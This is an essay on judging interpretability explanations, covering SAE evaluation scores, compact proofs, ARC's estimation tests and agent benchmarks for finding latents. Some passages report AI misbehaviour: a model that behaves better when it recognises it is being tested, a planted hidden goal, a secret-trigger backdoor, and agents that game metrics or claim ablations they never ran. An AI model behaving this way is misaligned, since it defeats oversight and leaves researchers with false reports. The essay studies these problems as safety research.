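A latent that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still turn by about 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a feature, it can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, which is below the usual threshold for a match but far from random. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, such a latent could reach only about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the causal editing score was still 0.681. This is stronger evidence than the 0.8 result that an SAE can do well on causal editing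 without having the network's features as its directions.

The encoder could still learn, so a latent could detect mentions of kindness accurately while adding a mostly random direction to the reconstruction. Its explanation score would then rightly be high, because the score measures only when the latent fires.

Chanin tested this by shuffling an SAE's directions. Each latent in the shuffled SAE fires on the same texts as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also built an SAE with random weights throughout and about the same number of active latents. In this table, TPP and SCR are SAEBench's two concept-removal tests:

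| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (SAEBench's original version) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing (larger set of tasks) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made the concept-removal and editing scores collapse but didn't change the probing or explanation scores. Probing and explanation scores don't use the decoder, so they can't reject a decomposition for errors in its directions, however large.

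This also helps explain the results of Korznikov and colleagues. Two of their three baselines restrict only the decoder, so it is unsurprising that those SAEs got good explanation scores. The third freezes the encoder, and only about 30% of its latents had an explanation score above 0.7.

The SAE with random weights scored worse on every test, so these scores can reject a completely random SAE if we know what a random one scores. Chanin points out that someone who saw only the probing score of 0.744 might mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one. With thousands of latents to choose from, one will often line up with a concept by chance.

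### Can reconstruction provide a pass mark?

Only explained variance always separated trained SAEs from partly random ones. But to reject an SAE without a baseline for comparison, we need to know how much variance it should explain. Soft-frozen SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design, so a threshold low enough to accept the ReLU SAEs would also accept the soft-frozen ones.

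Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data to show that a respectable score can mean little. They made 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents.

When all the features were equally common, Batch Top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Batch Top-k recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as recovered if some latent has a similarity above 0.8 to it. A Top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

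Every point in this data is an exact sum of features, so the correct decomposition would explain 100% of the variance, and 71% is poor by comparison. For a language model, we don't know how much variance the best possible sparse description would explain, so 71% might be poor or close to the limit.

Explained variance may still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a more realistic artificial test in which features are correlated. With 20 active latents, the order by explained variance was exactly the order by feature recovery:

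| SAE design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Batch Top-k | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Four SAEs are a small sample, and the ranking may not carry over to language models. Top-k's large advantage on the first set of artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the trained one.

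### What does it mean for two SAEs to score equally?

If a score varies when the SAE hasn't changed, small differences in that score can't be used to tell SAEs apart. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the tests' random choices, such as which examples they used. The standard deviation was at most 0.3% of the average score for probing with five latents, and 16–39% for TPP when the test removed between 2 and 50 latents.

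From the standard deviation $s$, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before one run of each is enough to tell them apart:

$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt2 \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t$, about 2.78, sets the confidence level at 95% and allows for $s$ being only roughly estimated from five runs.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
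|---|---|---|
| Probing, larger set of tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, original version, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself, so one SAE must score nearly twice as high as another for a single run to show that it is better.

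Two SAEs may score equally because the test is too noisy to separate them, in which case more runs might show a difference. Or their average scores may really be the same, and then only a different test could separate them. Korznikov and colleagues report explanation scores of 0.90 and 0.88 from one run of 200 latents per SAE. Chanin's scores with 200 latents had standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.012, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise, or it could be a small but real advantage for the trained SAE.

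Retraining adds more noise. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 scores he calculated reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including SAEBench's original probing test with one latent, a different version won with each seed. A researcher who trained each version once would have picked a winner largely by chance. An AI agent using such a score to search for better SAEs would have the same problem.

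Reconstruction scores are therefore the most precise, but they are also the furthest from what researchers want to know. Because of that precision, the tie between Li's five DINOv2 SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity is fairly convincing, and much more so than a tie on TPP would be.

### When a better SAE gets a lower score

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and compared their scores with how well they had recovered those features. He also built a perfect SAE by hand, using 4,096 of the true directions and the right amount of each.

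SCR did badly. It trains a classifier to recognise one concept, such as a profession, on data where another concept, such as gender, always accompanies it. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much less the classifier relies on gender. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs with better feature recovery tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

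TPP measures whether removing latents for one class, such as one profession, damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for others. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with recovery. On Gemma, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, as though training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Both were also among the tests that detected the shuffled SAE, so a score can reject a gross error and still be useless for choosing between two reasonable SAEs.

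Probing did better, correlating positively with recovery for every group of concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent. But probing accuracy approached its maximum even when recovery was incomplete. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Testing the latents that are used most

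Most explanation scores are averages that weight every latent equally, but some latents are more active than others. In a study of more than 600 SAEs with thousands of latents each, Zhang and Wang (2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*) found that the ten latents that fire most often typically account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Errors about those latents distort more explanations than errors about rare ones.

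Zhang and Wang start from a definition of what a dictionary is for. It should be a set of "atomic interpretable units", the basic terms in which people explain what a model does. They derive five requirements:

- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- No latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

They propose an explanation score called DAME to test the requirement that latents don't mix concepts. It sorts latents into four groups by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation. For each latent, it shows a language model the explanation and three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and asks the model to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

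Ranking can reveal errors that yes-or-no scoring misses. Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial features with known explanations and wrote a false version of each that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME scored the true explanation higher for all 80 features. An older method that predicts the strength of activation did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The false explanations were right about when each feature fires, so yes-or-no scoring had almost no information to distinguish them from the true ones.

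On real SAEs, DAME scored the most dominant quarter of latents at 61.8% and the rest at 64.1%. The difference is small and didn't appear in Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. But it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often and when they changed the models that write and judge the explanations. A score that counts all latents equally would not reveal this difference.

Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions have a similarity of at least 0.7. Latents in the most dominant quarter typically belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average latent.

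Some of these pairs may come from sharding, in which several latents add nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations changed the model's predictions in much the same way. If "colour" were split like this, each explanation would mention only one piece, and a reader might never realise the pieces belong together. The usual scores for reconstruction, sparsity and unused latents can all be good when this happens.

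The new measures can also miss wrong decompositions. DAME depends only on how strongly each latent activates, so shuffling the directions would not change it, just as it did not change the older explanation score. Uniformly random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so a dictionary of them would contain almost no near-duplicates and would easily pass the first requirement. The framework could reject either SAE only by its reconstruction error, which is the framework's measure of completeness.

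The framework also needs someone to choose the concepts and their level of detail. If the concepts are three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one latent for each meets the requirements, and one with a latent for each of the nine coloured shapes doesn't. If the concepts are the nine coloured shapes, the result is reversed. Zhang and Wang make this choice explicit, but their requirements don't determine it.

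### Several good answers or a bad one

Several decompositions that pass the same score may all be good, in which case their non-uniqueness is not a problem for a verifier. For example, if a researcher claims only that Li's five SAEs describe the activations accurately and sparsely, all five should pass.

But several decompositions may also pass because the score doesn't measure what is wrong with one of them. The original SAE and the shuffled one both have an explanation score of 0.790, so a researcher who took that score as evidence about their directions would be misled. A score with this flaw can't serve as a verifier, even if only one decomposition is right.

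We can't tell from the scores alone which of these has happened, so controls are useful. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three restricted SAEs alongside any new design and comparing them on every score used to support it. If a nearly random SAE scores as well as the new design, that score is no evidence that the new design has found the network's features.

But a control can only reveal the kinds of error researchers build into it. Random directions are easy to build in, but absorption, where a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", appears in ordinary, fully trained SAEs. Such an SAE could beat every random baseline by a wide margin and still have gaps in the features a researcher most wants to study.

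## Can an explanation be checked without there being only one right one?

Researchers can check an explanation by testing what it lets them do, even if other explanations are also right. It might shorten a proof about a network, predict the network's average behaviour with little compute, recover an algorithm that someone built in, or lead an auditor to a planted objective. Several explanations can pass each test, and what a pass guarantees depends on the test.

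### Turning an explanation into a proof

Suppose a researcher claims that a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers by attending mostly to the largest one and copying it to the output. If the claim is true, it should make it easier to prove that the network usually gives the right answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

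They trained 151 one-layer transformers on the task with different seeds. Each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A computer can try them all to find each network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This is a valid proof, but it uses no explanation of the network and would be impractical for one with many more possible inputs.

A compact proof replaces the exhaustive check with a shorter calculation $C$ on the network's weights. The researchers first prove that

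$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this type}$$

and then run $C$ on the network they care about. The explanation determines what $C$ can skip. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly affects the network, $C$ doesn't have to check every order. But $C$ must also allow for everything the explanation leaves out, so it assumes that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most harm.

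| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes even less compute, but its bound is much lower because the explanation doesn't fit the weights exactly.

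A wrong explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false. The test is as sound as a proof checker in this respect, no matter who wrote the explanation or how they found it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. Two explanations can both do well, and sometimes neither is better, because one gives a tighter bound and the other gives a proof that takes less compute to check.

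The proof, though, establishes the network's accuracy and supports the explanation only indirectly, because it is hard to see how a badly mistaken account could lead to a bound that is tight and takes little compute. Someone also has to define the property to prove, which is easy to do exactly for "gives the largest of four numbers" but not for "answers honestly".

A low bound is harder to interpret than a high one. When Gross and colleagues left one mathematical trick out of the third proof, the average bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although their understanding of the network hadn't changed. The score therefore depends on the skill of the person writing the proof as well as on the explanation. They also found that small unexplained errors in different parts of a network can together make the bound useless. The errors may largely cancel in practice, but without information about them, the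 person writing the proof has to assume that they all add up in the same direction.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation for this. Renormalisation is a family of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale while tracking what the discarded details contribute. They don't expect a network to have a single canonical renormalisation scheme. Several descriptions could be acceptable if each came with a limit on how much the details it ignores can affect the result. So far this is a research agenda without results.

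### Rival explanations of the same networks

The most interesting test of compact proofs used networks that researchers had already explained in two different ways. These networks learn to combine permutations of five objects, which are ways of rearranging them. There are 120 such permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. With this operation, they form the group $S_5$. A network takes two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

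*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that such networks turn $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiply them and convert the product back into a permutation. This works because each permutation can be represented by a matrix so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. On their account, each neuron is tied to a set of permutations, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. When the right answer lies outside the set, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside it. Together, many neurons narrow the options to one.

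Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The weights of related neurons come from a small set of vectors, and applying a permutation only shuffles these vectors among themselves. In their main example, there are five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. If a network follows this pattern exactly, its score for an answer $z$ depends only on

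$$x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$$

where $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$. When $z$ is the right answer, $xy$, this becomes $x^{-1}xy\,y^{-1}$, which leaves every object where it was. All 14,400 pairs of permutations are therefore the same problem in disguise, and checking one of them is enough.

Real networks follow the pattern only roughly, so the proof has to deal with the difference:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
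2. Find the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above all the others.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's deviations could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which some of the margin is left.

For instance, if the margin is 10 and the deviations can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must also rank the right answer first.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every pair of inputs took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and proved 100% accuracy. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The proof based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. They couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account alone either, because it doesn't specify how the network carries out the multiplication.

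The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and in others some of the expected neurons were missing. In the 55% of networks without these departures, the average bound was 91.7%. The test thus exposed gaps in an explanation that the researchers themselves believed, which is what we would want from a verifier.

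The coset account's score of 0% is not good evidence that it is false. The coset proof failed because it had to assume the worst about everything the account did not specify, and a better proof might give a higher score. The neurons in all the networks show both the pattern that Stander and colleagues described and the one that Chughtai and colleagues described. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have the new structure exactly when they have both older patterns. The two rival accounts were each right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together.

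This case is more hopeful than the XOR networks, which had thousands of valid explanations, because here a fuller explanation incorporated the two competing ones. But the networks have a single hidden layer, and a computer can already check every input in about two seconds. The compact proof would save more time for larger groups, because its computing time grows with the square of the group's size, while that of the exhaustive check grows with the cube. Even so, these networks are far simpler than a language model.

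### Predicting a network without running it

Compact proofs are so hard to scale because they have to assume the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work by Gross and colleagues, has a related approach that doesn't need that assumption. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes its aim as using a deep understanding of a network to verify that the network won't behave dangerously, with explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language.

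In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set out a concrete test. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. An explanation passes if a program can use it to make an estimate that is at least as good, in about the time those $N$ runs would take:

$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

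If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 inputs measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation would have to match that precision with the same amount of compute.

A good explanation could let us estimate the probability of a rare event from far fewer samples. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three things are true of it at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and we need only about three million samples to estimate it. Without knowing the structure, we would need about $10^{18}$.

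An explanation could pass a check just by stating the answer. ARC therefore requires it to work for a whole family of questions about the network, with the error averaged over random questions from that family. The explanation also can't be much longer than the network's list of weights, so a table of answers won't fit if the family is large.

ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning that the program deduces it from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. If a network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs, sampling suggests that it always returns 1. If nothing in the network's structure supports this, a mechanistic estimator may count only those hundred inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so this part of the test depends on its researchers' judgement, though they usually agree about which methods qualify.

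Passing the test guarantees good predictions but not human understanding. ARC expects that explanations of real networks could be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible. ARC also does not require the program to check that the explanation is true. It relies on the method being accurate on average across training runs, so it verifies the method of producing explanations rather than any particular explanation.

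The best results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and work out how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and more complicated statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of over 100. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width.

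We can't yet learn much about explanations from this success, because a random network has learned nothing that needs explaining. Still, the score is objective enough for a public contest, and ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have invited people to improve on these estimates.

#### How small does a trained network have to be?

Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network on this task handles two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC deduced its error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC's estimate roughly matched sampling for a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers. Despite substantial effort, ARC has not matched sampling for a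 432-parameter network that handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

In the larger network, the researchers found that one of the 16 hidden neurons roughly tracks the largest number up to a certain point in the list, and that others track the largest number when one entry is left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the handmade network's neurons to those of the trained network, so they don't count the trained one as understood. A less demanding test might have accepted their account because it describes several neurons correctly and leads to an algorithm that works, even though the trained network may use a different one.

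ARC also has a stricter score, surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, because each check could have gone either way. Comparing pairs of coefficients adds another 4, and finding that two pairs are equal to within about one part in 2,000 adds 22, for a total of about 40 bits. ARC calls an explanation complete if its total, plus any surprise left over in the network's actual accuracy, is no more than the information that training put into the network.

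This rules out explanations that only check every case, because in a deep network the number of cases would exceed the information in the weights. It allows more than one answer, since two explanations could have the same total. But nobody knows exactly how much information training put into the weights, and ARC says only that 40 bits is a plausible match.

Even with a perfect estimator, someone would have to specify what to estimate. In a 2026 account of its plans, ARC describes training a model until the model's estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. This requires a mathematical function that scores outputs as good or bad.

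### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose algorithm they built in themselves. Tracr, a tool from DeepMind, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which component carries out each step. The resulting networks don't look much like real ones. InterpBench, a later benchmark, addresses this by training transformers so that chosen components follow a known algorithm and the others have little effect.

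The correct circuits in these networks are known, so we can count the components that an interpretability method missed and the ones it wrongly included. This is impossible for an ordinary language model. If a method fails on these easy cases, it probably shouldn't be trusted on harder ones.

Success is less informative, because the designer has already decided what the parts are and given each a clear job, and these are the things that are hard to work out in an ordinary network. In AlgZoo's hand-built network for ten numbers, we can state every hidden neuron's role in a sentence. In the trained network for the same task, most of the neurons that ARC hasn't explained are densely connected to one another. A method could do very well on the hand-built network and make no progress on the trained one.

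The answer key can also be too strict because it lists only one correct circuit. A different description may score lower even if it predicts the network's behaviour and the effects of interventions just as well. This kind of benchmark avoids the problem of non-uniqueness by choosing one answer in advance, which nobody can do for a network they didn't design.

### Finding a planted objective

Auditing games apply the same idea to large models. In a study by Marks and colleagues, researchers used fine-tuning to give a language model a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites this as an example of an objective test of whether people can understand a model. The result is easy to judge because the people who planted the goal know what it is. The auditors' method doesn't matter, so two teams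 using SAEs with quite different dictionaries could both pass.

A pass shows that the auditors found the goal, but not that their description of the model's internals was right, because they could have guessed the goal from its behaviour. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training. If auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, they have no answer key to check whether they missed something.

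A safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the difference. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. They identified a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

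This result is useful because it shows that the 0% could not be taken at face value. But nobody knew the true rate beforehand, so nobody could check the 8% against it. Subtracting a direction might make a model behave badly for unrelated reasons, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty in this kind of work.

### Is partial understanding enough?

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and turned to tasks with measurable outcomes. Progress towards full understanding had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that matter in today's much more capable models. It now thinks the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems to make a difference. The team insists on measurable tasks because researchers can easily fool themselves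 about their progress. For example, it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reduced their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but it couldn't say what a lower error meant for understanding a model, or how low the error would need to be.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. It recommends trying the simplest methods first when researchers already know what they are looking for.

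On this view, differences between SAEs trained with different seeds matter only if they make the SAEs worse at some task. But the task may be a poor proxy for the real aim. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully.

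Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons to aim for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). First, behaviour sometimes can't distinguish between the hypotheses we care about, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to. He compares looking inside the model to using a debugger instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Second, future AI systems may be very different from today's, and we can't tell when a safety method will stop working if we don't know why it works.

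Gao also argues that full understanding can be measured. In one of his tests, a program uses written explanations of a network's features to predict how active each feature should be, and the experimenter replaces the real activations with these predictions. If the explanations are complete, the network should perform as well as before. Another test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations in ways that shouldn't matter if a proposed circuit is correct, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

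Neither test requires the explanation to be unique, and both are much harder to do well on than SAEBench. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker versions. He sees this as plenty of room for measurable progress. But although wrong explanations fail the strongest tests, nobody has yet seen a good explanation of a large model pass one.

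Gao cites circuits for simple behaviours as evidence of progress. A 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" task contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is inexact because his team used new networks trained to have few connections.

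One reply to his post argues that no human can reach the goal. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could overturn it, and a large model contains too much detail for that. The reply adds that if we settle for answers that are well supported but not certain, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

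This view has some merit, and the two camps agree more about testing than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind accepts that a successful prediction about a model's internals can serve as a task, and Gao wants objective scores. They disagree more about questions that no available task can answer, such as how a future model will behave in a situation nobody can yet create. Success on today's tasks is weak evidence about that behavior, and a good explanation of why a method works would be more useful.

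### What if two explanations disagree about a new input?

A common objection to all these tests is that two explanations can pass on every input tried so far and still disagree about the next one. Sometimes researchers can use that disagreement to decide between them.

In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, for example, Gross and colleagues found that the part that copies numbers works properly only for numbers above about 6. One possible explanation is that the network copies the largest number, and another is that it does so only if that number is at least 7. The two explanations disagree about inputs made up entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, which are only $7^4$, or 2,401, of the 16.8 million possible inputs. A test of 1,000 random inputs would have an 87% chance of missing all of these. But anyone who compares the explanations can see where they differ and run the network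 on inputs such as 3, 1, 5, 2 to find out which is right.

This works because both explanations make definite predictions, and because the disputed inputs are easy to find and safe to try. A program can then search for the inputs on which the explanations differ most, and testing those is usually much more informative than testing random ones. The experiment is impossible if an explanation is too vague to make a prediction. For example, "this latent represents physics" isn't specific enough to predict what the network will do with a particular sentence.

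Two explanations may also predict the same output for every input, as the matrix and coset accounts did for a network that combines permutations perfectly. Researchers then need an intervention inside the network for which the accounts predict different results. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't fit, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions were weak evidence for that account. If two accounts agree about every possible intervention as well as every output, as when they differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a neuron, there is no disagreement about the network to settle.

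The hardest disputes to settle are about inputs that nobody can find. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains a secret phrase. People who disagree about whether such a phrase exists make different predictions, but only someone who knows the phrase can run the experiment. A proof about average accuracy may not help either. The 95.31% accuracy bound for the largest-number networks leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the proof doesn't constrain what the network does. ARC's methods are aimed at this problem, and their advantage over sampling grows as events get rarer, but ARC has shown this only for random networks.

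In other cases, researchers know which situation they need but can't create it. If we want to know how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, an ordinary test changes what we want to observe. Researchers tried to get around this in Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the direction for test awareness. But this works only if the direction represents test awareness and little else, which is another explanation that someone has to check.

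## What happens when AI agents search for features against these scores?

A test that occasionally accepts a wrong explanation does little harm when a person uses it on a few candidates, but much more when an AI agent uses it on thousands. Suppose a dictionary of 131,072 latents contains three that represent Portuguese, and a test accepts all three but also accepts one in every 1,000 wrong latents. If an agent tests the whole dictionary, about 134 latents will pass, and about 131 of them will be wrong. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no wrong proofs, however many a program submits.

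Picking the highest score has a similar effect if the scores are noisy. If an agent scores 150 equally good candidates once each, the best score will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. An agent that sees its scores can also learn where the test is weak. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that an agent told to raise a metric can exploit a flaw in it without doing the underlying research.

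Interpretability otherwise suits agents. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls it a "dream problem" for them because the experiments need only a model and some compute, and agents can test many claims by intervening on the model. He argues that the bottleneck is now reviewing agents' work and trusting it. Some agents said they had run ablations (experiments that switch off a component), but their code contained none. His group is building a second agent to check this work, but doesn't yet know how to evaluate the checker.

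### Finding one latent among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a narrow version of this search. The agents used ready-made dictionaries for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with 131,072 latents. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or tax filing, and had to submit the one latent that best represents it. The agent could write its own texts and see which latents fired on them, but it never saw the texts and prompts used for scoring.

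For each task, the researchers had already chosen a reference latent, either from a public collection or by testing candidates themselves. They scored each submission in three ways and averaged the results:

- Rank compares how prominent the submitted latent and the reference latent are among all the latents that fire on texts expressing the concept.
- Selectivity measures how well the latent separates those texts from similar and unrelated ones.
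- Steering measures how much the concept appears in the model's output when the researchers add the latent's direction to its activations.

The table gives the average over all tasks for the reference latents and four of the agents:

| Latents chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (the reference) | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
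| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |

Kimi K3 had the best overall score and the best selectivity, and Grok 4.6 had the best steering. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that recognise a concept, but only about half as good at finding latents that produce it.

The agents ran some good experiments. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a latent that fired strongly on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", saw the latent fire on those too, and rejected it because it detected the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, the same agent ran the right experiment but misread the result, and submitted a latent that had fired more strongly on its English text than on its Portuguese text.

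### Could an agent beat the reference?

The reference latent is specific to one dictionary. For Portuguese, it is latent 41424 at layer 9, and an SAE trained with a different seed might have no latent with that direction. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent can search a given dictionary, and a perfect score wouldn't show that the dictionary lists the model's parts.

An agent doesn't have to find the reference latent to do well, though. Selectivity and steering don't depend on the reference, and the rank score can exceed 100. If $r$ is the submitted latent's average place among all the latents in the dictionary, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference latent's, then

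$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{ref}}}{r + r_{\text{ref}}}$$

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's latent for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly, as the reference latent did, and steered slightly better, with a score of 88.75 against 85.00. But it ranked 643rd on average, while the reference latent ranked 13th, so its rank score was only 4. Its overall score was 64.24, compared with 95.00 for the reference.

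The rank score drops sharply with small differences in rank near the top. A latent in 39th place would get only 50 points on this task, despite ranking ahead of 99.97% of the dictionary. The reference latent also limits how high others can score. If it came first on every text, no other latent could score above 100. Tan and colleagues have a reason to reward prominence, since a faint latent may not be the model's main representation of a concept. But someone who wants to detect Portuguese reliably might prefer a faint latent that fires only on Portuguese.

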